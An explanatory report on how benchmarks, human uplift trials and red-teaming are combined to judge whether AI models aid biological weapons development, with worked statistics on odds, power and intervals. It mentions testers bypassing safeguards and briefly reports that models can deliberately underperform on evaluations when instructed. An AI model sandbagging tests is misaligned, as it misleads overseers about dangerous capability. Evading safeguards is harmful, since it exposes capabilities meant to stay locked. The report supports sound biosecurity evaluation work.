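# How official assessments combine benchmarks, human trials and expert testing to judge whether AI aids biological weapons development

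## What the assessments have to judge

Biological uplift is how much using AI improves a person's ability to carry out a weapons-relevant biological task, compared with a stated baseline. Biological attacks have been very rare, in part because few people have both the wish to do harm and the necessary knowledge and laboratory skill. An AI model that can explain a procedure, help plan it and work out why it failed might help more people gain that knowledge and skill. Since 2024, an international expert report, a UK government institute and the US National Academies have each tried to judge how much AI changes the risk of such attacks.

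Assessments have to consider two kinds of AI. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer in ordinary language and can guide a user step by step. AI-enabled biological tools are trained on biological data, such as protein structures and gene sequences, and predict or design molecules. Most experiments on uplift have studied general-purpose models.

Organisations use the word "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments that give some people AI and others none, collects several definitions. A paper from RAND, a US research institute, defines it as any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Security Institute ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has applied it to the difference between one model version and the next.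 These are different quantities, since a new model may be much better than its predecessor and still give a user little more than a search engine does.

Uplift is also narrower than risk. Risk depends on people's ability to do harm, but also on how many want to, whether anyone stops them, and how bad the result would be.

### Four things to fix first

Whether AI helps people build biological weapons depends on who is using it, which stage of the work it helps with, what it is compared with, and which model and safeguards are involved.

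The people AI might help range from novices, who have little or no hands-on laboratory experience, to trained scientists and those working in state weapons programmes. Novices have the most to learn, while trained biologists need less help to become dangerous and can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. The second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly enables novices or mainly makes existing experts more efficient. There is little public evidence on state programmes because much of the relevant data is classified.

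The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, divides the making of a biological threat into the stages of ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification (steps that increase an attack's social effect). In plainer terms, a would-be attacker has to plan, acquire materials, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent and deliver it. Help at one stage does not guarantee success at the others. Someone with an excellent plan may still fail in the laboratory, where success often depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually gain by doing or watching and find hard to explain in writing.

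*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal gain beyond what conventional tools (search engines, open documents and ordinary software) already enable. Trials therefore usually compare AI users with an internet-only control group, whose members may use the web but not AI models. The paper proposes a third arm in which the AI works alone, to show whether the human contributes anything or merely relays the model's output. If members of the control group secretly consult a chatbot, the trial understates what AI adds.

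Finally, assessments have to judge the model itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers run many biological evaluations before they add safeguards, to see the full extent of what a model can do. The model they test therefore differs from the product the public uses, and the difference is greater for some products than for others. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that the institute's testers needed ten minutes to get round one model's safeguards and more than seven hours for those of another model released six months later. Users can cheaply strip the safeguards from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

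*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's danger threshold as "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. The threshold specifies who is helped, what the help is compared with and what that person could then do, but it gives no number for "material".

### Where the evidence comes from

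Assessors draw on four kinds of evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a model is scored, often against human experts. It is easy to repeat and allows comparison between models, but no user takes part, so it does not show what a person could do with the model.

An uplift trial compares how people perform with and without access to a model. Participants in a written trial produce a plan, a protocol or a set of answers, while those in a laboratory trial do physical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes the same distinction between knowledge-based uplift and "real" uplift.

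In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model to find out what dangerous help it can give. Unlike a fixed benchmark, red-teamers can follow up an unexpected answer. But as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, red-teaming reports rarely include a baseline, so the reports seldom show how much of the help was available without the model.

Developer reports are companies' own accounts of their testing. They lead to a developer safety decision, which is a formal finding on whether a model reaches, or may reach, a danger threshold that triggers extra safeguards. In 2025 several companies added safeguards on the "may reach" basis because they could not rule out that their models would help novices, which is a weaker finding than showing that they do. Developer reports also tend to include results from the other three streams, so an assessor who treats them as independent confirmation risks counting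 the same test twice.

### Why no study tests the real outcome

The direct experiment would ask people to make a biological weapon with and without AI, and count the successes. Nobody can run this experiment, for both legal and ethical reasons. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who carry out or publish work close to it may inadvertently break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The experiment would also be unethical because any participant who succeeded would have made a biological weapon. Even a purely written study can create an information hazard, meaning knowledge that does harm once others have it.

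Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need skills similar to those of a dangerous task. Examples include culturing low-risk bacteria and synthesising a pharmaceutical. How useful the results are depends on how similar the skills are. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a sound experiment with a badly chosen outcome measure gives a credible answer to the wrong question, and a larger sample does not fix this.

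Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether a proxy task is suitable. Researchers would describe tasks along several dimensions, calculate how far apart any two tasks are, and accept a proxy only if performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks. The suggested threshold is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in scores not used to fit the prediction. This would be an improvement on choosing proxies by intuition. But researchers can run the check only between tasks that are safe to perform, so experts must still judge how well results on the nearest safe task apply to the dangerous one.

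Most proxies also cover only a single step, while an attacker must complete the whole chain. A harmless task may never trigger the filters that developers build to catch dangerous requests, so success on it is weak evidence of how a safeguarded product would respond to a dangerous one. These errors bias the results in different directions, and Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

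### Reading the numbers

Suppose 100 people in a trial attempt the same harmless laboratory task. Fifty can use an AI model and the web, while the other 50 can use only the web. Twenty people in the AI group succeed, compared with ten in the web-only control group.

The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, which here is 40% over 20%, or 2. The odds ratio compares odds, which are successes divided by failures. The odds are 20 to 30 (0.67) with AI and 10 to 40 (0.25) without it, so the odds ratio is 2.7. When AI helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the risk ratio, slightly if success is rare and by a wide margin if it is common.

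The UK AI Security Institute reported that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the control group had succeeded (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% with AI, which is 2.7 times as likely.

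A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. In the invented trial, the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.04 to 3.8, so the data fit anything from a trivial benefit to a near-quadrupling. With ten people per group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 8.6, and we could not tell from the data whether AI helps or hinders.

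Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. If AI raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with 50 people per group would detect the difference only 50% to 60% of the time, depending on the statistical test. With ten people per group, the chance falls below 20%. A small trial that finds "no significant effect" is therefore weak evidence that AI has no effect.

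How much power a trial needs is open to dispute. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95%, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives more weight to avoiding false positives in a young field. It proposes lowering the customary significance threshold (the rate of false alarms a test tolerates when no effect exists) from 0.05 to 0.005 for novel claims. At a fixed sample size, a stricter threshold reduces power. The invented trial would need a little over 200 people per group to meet both recommendations.

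Relative uplift is a ratio, while absolute uplift is a difference in percentage points, and the two can rank the same results in opposite orders. A rise from 1% to 3% has a ratio of 3 but adds only two points, while a rise from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5 but adds twenty. For a more realistic example, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated what share of three groups could synthesise a virus in a laboratory, first at baseline and then with a hypothetical future AI coaching them. The last three columns below are calculated from his estimates.

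| Group | People | Able at baseline | Able with AI coach | Ratio | Points gained | Extra people able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 | 30,000 |
| Science and engineering bachelor's graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 | 2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 million |

The PhDs gain most in percentage points and least by ratio, and they add by far the fewest people. These are unmeasured judgements about a scenario, but they show why "AI doubles success" means little without the baseline and the size of the group.

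A ratio cannot be calculated when nobody in the control group succeeds, because that would require dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if the true baseline is zero, but a small trial may not show whether it is. No successes among ten people is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 26%.

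### Listing evidence and integrating it

An assessment can simply list a benchmark score, a trial result and a company's precaution, note that uncertainty remains, and state a conclusion. Each item may be accurate, but the reader can't tell whether the conclusion would change if one of them turned out to be wrong.

Explicit integration means stating how each piece of evidence bears on the question, how much weight it gets and how the pieces together lead to the conclusion. Righetti's model does this for attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. Its six parameters are the number of people of each type, the share who could make the virus, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of people who would die. He then supposes that a trial finds AI enables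 a further 10% of bachelor's graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI also helps to produce workable attack plans. On his estimates, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

His 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, nearly a hundredfold, and he acknowledges that the estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. The model is imprecise, but it lets a critic who thinks that far fewer people would ever try change that one number and see how much the estimate changes.

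Assessors can combine findings without using a numerical method, but the findings must be in comparable form. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template that includes the population and task, the AI access, the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period. For the invented trial, an assessor might write that among novices doing a harmless laboratory task over eight weeks, access to a named model without safeguards doubled the success rate (interval 1.04 to 3.8) compared with the internet alone. Any claim about weapons needs a further argument, and this format lets the reader see where that argument begins.

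### The assessments

Three bodies of work supply the official conclusions:

- May 2024, January 2025 and February 2026: the *International AI Safety Report*, in an interim and two full editions. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. It synthesises existing research on general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations.
- March 2025: the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from a US expert committee. It examines AI-enabled biological tools, leaves general-purpose chatbots outside its scope, and is not intended as a threat assessment.
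- 18 December 2025: the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws mainly on the institute's own tests of more than 30 AI systems over two years.

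## Knowledge and troubleshooting benchmarks

Benchmarks are the most common way to test whether a model could help with dangerous biology. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, examined what eight AI companies had published about their testing. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks also appeal to anyone writing an official assessment because their results are easy to compare.

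### How a biology benchmark is built

Specialists, usually with PhDs, write the questions, and other specialists review them. Textbook facts are easy to turn into questions but also easy to look up, so several newer tests concentrate on troubleshooting. The test-taker reads about an experiment that has gone wrong and has to work out why, or what to do next. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that makes many of these tests, explains in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that practical work often depends on interpreting ambiguous results, a skill people learn more from lab meetings and corridor conversations than from books.

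A computer can grade multiple-choice answers against a key, but open-ended answers need a judge with a scoring guide, and that judge is now often another AI model. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built such a grader at RAND, described in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, but concluded that they could not say how well it worked without a more rigorous study of its accuracy. The choice of judge also matters. The developer Reflection compared its open-weight model Beam with 12 others in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Three of the compared models served as a jury for one open-ended test, so each helped grade its own answers.

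The organisers set the expert baseline by asking specialists to take the test. SecureBio often gives each expert only the questions closest to their own field. This makes the comparison more demanding for the AI, since a virologist who works on one family of viruses may know little about another. But it also means each expert's score is based on fewer questions. On one SecureBio test, an OpenAI model outscored every specialist except one, who had answered only two questions.

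### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known of these benchmarks. The original version has 322 questions, many with images, on practical matters such as isolating viruses, growing tissue and finding out why an experiment failed. SecureBio chose methods that could serve both legitimate research and misuse, left out overtly hazardous material, and tried to avoid questions whose answers are on the internet.

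In the recommended format, each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones and no others. There is no partial credit, and guessing rarely works. A random guess succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements (16 possible selections) and about 0.1% of the time with ten (1,024 possible selections), compared with 25% on an ordinary four-option question.

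The format also magnifies differences in knowledge. Suppose that every question had five statements and the test-taker judged each one independently. Someone who was right about 74% of the statements would get all five right on 22% of the questions, while someone who was right about 88% would do so on 53%.

Götting and colleagues (2025) introduced the test and found that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, while OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had already matched the median virologist, according to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025). In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that had previously beaten every expert.

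These percentiles rank models only against the virologists SecureBio recruited. They also stop being useful once a model outscores all of those virologists, because a better model can't rank any higher.

SecureBio released a revised version of the VCT in July 2026 with 279 questions, of which 172 need images. Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on the other 107. The best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts. Anyone can therefore download a model that scores more than twice as high as experts on the text questions. The score doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is better at virology than GPT-5.5, because the two took different sets of questions and only GPT-5.5 had to interpret images.

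SecureBio has built three related tests, none of which uses images. One covers routine molecular biology, another covers laboratory work with human pathogens that worry biosecurity experts, and the third, World-Class Biology, covers rare specialist knowledge.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | GPT-5.5 pre-release, April 2026 | Best of 13 open-weight models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
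| VCT, original, with images | 322 | 22.1% (mean) | 52.0% | not tested |
| VCT, revised, text only | 107 | 21.1% | not tested | 56.4% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | median below 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | median below 31% | 64.7% | 61.0% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | mean below 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% |

The two model columns are only roughly comparable. For example, Reflection used a July 2026 release of the human pathogen test, which came out after SecureBio had tested GPT-5.5. Small differences within a column also mean little. Beam came first among the open-weight models on the human pathogen test, but only one percentage point, or one question out of 100, separated the top five.

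The margins of error in such reports can understate the uncertainty in a score. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, after running the test at least ten times. That margin is far too small to account for the choice of questions. If we treat the 322 questions as a sample of all the practical problems in virology, the 95% interval could extend up to about 5 points either side of the score. That uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between 52% and 22%, but it could explain many of the gaps between models.

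### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute has two private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry. Each contains more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. The model isn't given answers to choose from, so the task is closer to answering a real user.

Experts scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. They held PhDs or had experience the institute considered equivalent, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. A policy specialist may not know why a cell culture died, so the institute's baseline is probably easier to beat than the VCT's, for which virologists answered questions in their own specialties.

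The institute reports model scores relative to the experts. Models first passed the biology baseline in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best were up to 60% above it, or about 61% of the available marks. On the troubleshooting questions, biology experts scored 44%. The best models scored almost 90% higher than that, for a total score of a little over 80%. A perfect score would be only 127% above the experts, so this part of the test already had limited room to measure further improvement.

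Another set of questions includes photographs like those a confused novice might take, such as colonies in a petri dish or an instrument reading. The institute based these questions on problems a novice would meet when following a protocol, and worded them as a novice might. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on the three tasks. Models scored much lower than experts until mid-2025, when they first outscored them. These results are more relevant to novices than most benchmark scores, because the model has to answer questions asked the way a novice would ask them.

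The institute also asks models to write complete protocols for dual-use procedures (with both legitimate and harmful uses). Two AI graders score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. The institute then tried selected protocols in a laboratory and found that they could work.

This check addresses the concern that graders of written tests might reward text that merely sounds competent, but it is only a partial validation. The institute reports only that the selected protocols proved feasible. Showing that the cut-off at 5 separates workable protocols from unworkable ones would also require trying protocols that scored below it. The check also does not show that a novice could carry out the selected protocols.

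### LAB-Bench, ProtocolQA and saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. Biology benchmarks have saturated quickly. Ho and Berg plotted results for a range of tests, using much of the data from Lenni Justen's 2025 comparison of models across biology benchmarks. Models mostly scored below the expert baselines in early 2023, but by June 2025 they scored clearly above them on most tests, and often close to full marks.

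One of the largely saturated tests is LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. It measures whether a model would make a useful research assistant, with sections on reading figures, handling DNA sequences and planning cloning experiments. For the ProtocolQA section, FutureHouse inserted errors into published protocols and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make in practice. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

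The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 1,273 questions, is also largely saturated. Its makers wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models. Ho and Berg compare many of its questions to a science quiz and consider the VCT much more informative than either test, because it targets practical knowledge that matters for working with viruses.

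The VCT isn't saturated in the same sense, since scores in the mid-50s leave plenty of room for improvement, but it is of little further use for comparing models with human experts. Models are also unlikely to reach 100%, because some of the reference answers may be wrong. When Reflection prepared training questions for Beam, it checked for such errors by treating an official answer as suspect if several attempts at the question agreed with each other but not with that answer.

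Overall scores can hide the difference between easy questions that every model now gets right and hard ones that only the newest can answer. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates them using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question distinguishes strong models from weak ones. If every model's θ is far above b, they all get the question right and the result adds no new information.

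Ellison and colleagues, writing for RAND, found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, but some hard ones still do. Recent progress has been greatest on the difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. This is good evidence that models are still improving, and not only on easy tasks. Whether those difficult tasks matter for risk is a theoretical judgement that benchmark data can't settle.

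### What a low score means

If a model can't answer questions about why an experiment failed, it probably can't coach someone through the experiment. A low score is therefore good evidence against a dangerous capability, provided the testers made a serious attempt to elicit the best help the model can give.

Refusals are the most obvious way a benchmark score can misrepresent a model's capability. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's human pathogen test, but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If refusals count as wrong answers, the score understates Opus 4's capability, and a user who gets past the safeguards would have access to a much more capable model than the score indicates. Leaving out the refusals helps, but the remaining questions may be the easier or less sensitive ones.

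Technical details can also lower a score. Reflection's prompt asked for answers in a format with a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the grading software treated their answers as missing until Reflection corrected for it. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), performance varied somewhat with the general instructions given to the model and the tools it could use. The UK institute acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do.

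A model's success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. On a computer-based DNA design task from SecureBio, Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 scored attempts (82%), or 77% if two further attempts that ran out of time are counted as failures. Given three tries at each of the task's ten versions, it solved every version at least once. That last result is the most relevant for a user who can recognise a good answer, while a novice who can't may do no better than 82%.

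A model might also underperform on purpose. The UK institute confirmed that models can do this subtly when instructed to, though by the end of 2025 it had not detected a model doing so unprompted.

### What a high score leaves open

A high score shows that the model can produce the right answers to the questions on the test, but it may be remembering them if the questions and answers leaked into its training data. Private tests such as the UK institute's reduce that risk but make it harder for outsiders to judge the questions. Models with web access can also find leaked answers during a test. Reflection ran into this problem when it built web-search exercises to train Beam, and had to block pages known to contain both the questions and the answers.

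Even if the answers haven't leaked, the questions come from experts, who know which details matter and include them. A novice whose experiment has failed may describe the wrong symptom, leave out the mistake that caused the failure, or not realise that anything is wrong. The model's knowledge is only useful to people who can elicit it. For example, in Reflection's own results, Beam and a rival model, Kimi K3, each scored at least 50% on the text part of the VCT, but when 20 novices used one or the other to plan a dangerous virological task, 17 scored zero. Refusals or a strict scoring guide could account for some of those zeros, so the trial doesn't isolate the novices' lack of skill as the cause.

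Comparing a model with experts also doesn't measure uplift. The VCT compares the score of a model working alone to that of a virologist with internet access. Novices don't take the test, with or without AI, so it provides neither of the scores needed to calculate their uplift. A model could outscore every virologist but add little for a user who can't apply its advice. A model that scores below the experts could still help a great deal if the user would otherwise be searching the web with no expert to ask.

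Developers sometimes compare their model with other models instead. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon placed its model's scores within the typical range for frontier models. Reflection likewise judged Beam partly by what other open-weight models could already do. This comparison is a reasonable way to judge what one more release would add, but it can't show that the existing models are safe. If every developer relies on it, the accepted level of capability can gradually rise with each generation of models.

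### Critics and replies

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argued that researchers were paying too much attention to what models know about biology and should instead analyze the whole chain from intention to release. It concluded that the models then available did not pose an immediate risk.

That conclusion is a poor guide to current models. It rested largely on studies of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and models have since overtaken experts on most of the tests described above. The argument about the chain is much less dated, because however good a model's answers become, they cannot show whether a user could obtain a laboratory.

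Ho and Berg raised similar doubts six months later. They considered a poor score a good sign that a model adds little risk, but called a high score "highly ambiguous". They also complained that companies disclosed too little about their unpublished tests for outsiders to interpret the results. Companies can legitimately withhold dangerous details, but Ho and Berg found that they also left out harmless ones, such as the range of possible scores.

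Sceptics put particular weight on physical skill, the part of tacit knowledge that people acquire through hands-on practice and that written questions can't test. Ho and Berg reply that virologists don't seem to rank this skill far above the other obstacles, and that some tacit knowledge can be put into words, as the VCT's questions show. They also note that many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the evaluations of the time gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that the possibility was too plausible to rule out.

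SecureBio, which makes some of these tests, said in its *2025 in Review* that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk is an open question, and made it a focus of its work for 2026. One way to narrow the gap between scores and risk is to give people the benchmark questions and let only some of them use AI, which turns the benchmark into an uplift trial.

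## Human trials of written plans and protocols

The first two controlled written trials, both published in early 2024, found no clear benefit from AI. Most trials since 2025 have found substantial benefits. Models improved a great deal in between, but researchers also changed the participants, tasks, safeguards and scoring, so the rise in reported effects doesn't measure how much more useful the models became. All of these trials had a control group that could use the internet but not AI.

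### The 2024 trials

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. Each team had three members, who could each spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. The main comparison involved 12 of the teams, three for each of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had an AI model from summer 2023. The trial used two models, both with their safeguards in place.

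Eight experts scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), so a strong score in one area could not make up for a fatal weakness in the other. For example, a plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2 overall, while a plan that scores 3 and 3 gets 3.

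The AI teams averaged 3.30 and the internet-only teams 3.52. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.22 points 64% of the time (p = 0.64). A 95% interval calculated from the 12 team scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. The trial provides good evidence against a large benefit from those models with their safeguards on, but little evidence about a small one. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would need ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22 points. Given how widely the teams' scores varied, they would need closer to 17 times as many.

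Refusals also limited the help the teams received. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users mostly went back to searching the web. The other answered more readily, but its users spent time checking its answers. One team said it had got the information it needed from this second model, but its plan scored the lowest of the 12.

The other three teams show how much depended on who was in a team. Two teams with little experience of biology or AI scored 2.12 and 1.25, although both had a model to help them. A team of AI specialists scored 5.24, the highest of all 15, and Mouton and colleagues put this down to careful reading of the scientific literature, not to the model. (That team also skipped the graders' group discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.)

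Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the 2023 models. That conclusion is stronger than their results support, because every model in the trial had safeguards. When a team couldn't get an answer, the safeguards may have blocked information the model was capable of providing.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4. The biologists with access used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students with access used the standard version with its safeguards. All participants completed five short research tasks covering different stages of making a biological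 threat. Experts who didn't know which participants had used AI scored the answers from 1 to 10.

Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and the average completeness score by 0.82 and 0.41 points. OpenAI noted that completeness might have risen partly because models produce long answers, while people searching the web don't always write down every detail they find.

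None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction. Running many tests makes it more likely that some results will look significant by chance, so the correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants make 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001.

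Such a strict threshold makes real effects hard to detect. With 25 people in each arm, a single test at the 0.05 level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). At the 0.001 level, the difference must be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. OpenAI acknowledged that the accuracy gain would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, it thought that missing a danger could be worse than raising a false alarm.

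OpenAI summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift". The measured gain was mild, but the trial could detect only very large effects, so it doesn't rule out a larger one. The trial also doesn't show that experts benefit more than students, because the experts used a model that refused less often. About 1% of the experts' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 10% of the students'.

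Walsh (2024) observed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same score differences in either study could have been statistically significant with many more participants. He also warned that reducing a plan to a score can hide why it would fail. Two plans might both score 3, one because of a basic misunderstanding and the other because of a mistake that a competent adviser could fix.

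### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic removed its models' safeguards for a series of trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring biological weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, recruited through two contracting companies, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute compared seven AI developers in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

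*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compiles the results of earlier trials (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model with stricter safeguards.

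Gupta and colleagues classify these ratios as descriptive, meaning that they come without a statistical test. To illustrate how uncertain the ratios could be with invented figures, suppose that the control group averaged 30%, the Opus 4 group 76% and the Sonnet 4 group 51%, with a standard deviation of 20 points within each group. With nine people per group, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.5 to 4.2 for Opus 4 and from about 1.0 to 2.9 for Sonnet 4. On those assumptions, the trial would be good evidence that Opus 4 helped, reasonable evidence that it helped more than Sonnet 4, and borderline evidence that Sonnet 4 helped at all.

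Anthropic later tested more qualified participants on a harder task. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the company's tests of that model, describes a trial in which people with PhD-level training wrote a protocol for a demanding virology task. Those who used the model scored about 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet.

Anthropic announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Its trials of that model reportedly involved 33 PhD-level biologists. In the virology trial, participants who used the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for the control group, a ratio of 1.7.

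In Anthropic's trials, the ratio of AI users' scores to the control group's fell from 2.53 to 1.97 and then to 1.7, but this does not show that the models became less helpful. The first trial used a different task and different participants, and skilled people tend to score higher without help, which leaves less room for a large ratio. If the control group scores 0.37, even perfect answers from every AI user would give a ratio of only 2.7.

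Counting serious mistakes gives a more useful comparison between models. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview tests, participants using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6. It would be surprising if Opus 4.6 were less helpful than Opus 4.5, the model it replaced. The groups were small, so the difference between the two Opus models may come from who was in each group.

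No participant produced a complete protocol, so a score of 0.64 doesn't mean that 64% of the protocols would work, or that any would. In a separate trial on catastrophic biological scenarios, the graders did not judge any plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. These results are specific to the models tested. Anthropic's *Model Report* (2026) lists newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026.

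### Converting odds into probabilities

In its trial, the UK AI Security Institute instead tested whether non-experts could write a feasible protocol at all. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of doing so, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 7.9. This is stronger evidence than any of Anthropic's ratios, because the whole interval lies far above 1 and the outcome is closer than a rubric score to what an assessor needs to know. In a simple trial in which each person writes one protocol, an interval that narrow would require at least 130 people per group.

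The size of the effect is still hard to interpret without knowing how many people in the control group succeeded. Suppose that 10% did:

- Their odds of success were 10 to 90, or 0.11.
- Multiplying by 4.7 gives the AI group odds of 0.52.
- Odds of 0.52 correspond to a success rate of 0.52/1.52, or 34%.
- The AI group was therefore 3.4 times as likely to succeed.

If 40% of the control group succeeded, its odds of success would be 0.67 and the AI group's would be 3.13, which is a success rate of 76%. The AI group would then be only 1.9 times as likely to succeed.

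The formula is risk ratio = OR / (1 − p + p × OR), where OR is the odds ratio and p is the control group's success rate. Applying it to both ends of the interval gives a risk ratio between 2.4 and 4.7 if 10% of controls succeeded, and between 1.6 and 2.1 if 40% did. The risk ratio comes close to the odds ratio of 4.7 only if almost nobody in the control group succeeded.

The example with the smaller ratio shows the larger effect in percentage points. There, AI enables 36 more people in every 100 to write a feasible protocol, compared with 24 more in the example with the ratio of 3.4.

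### Novices answering benchmark questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift trial based on eight benchmarks ("in silico" means on a computer). The AI company Scale AI and SecureBio, with university collaborators, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They had far more time than OpenAI's participants, up to 13 hours for the most involved task. The AI group could use several commercial models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with safeguards on.

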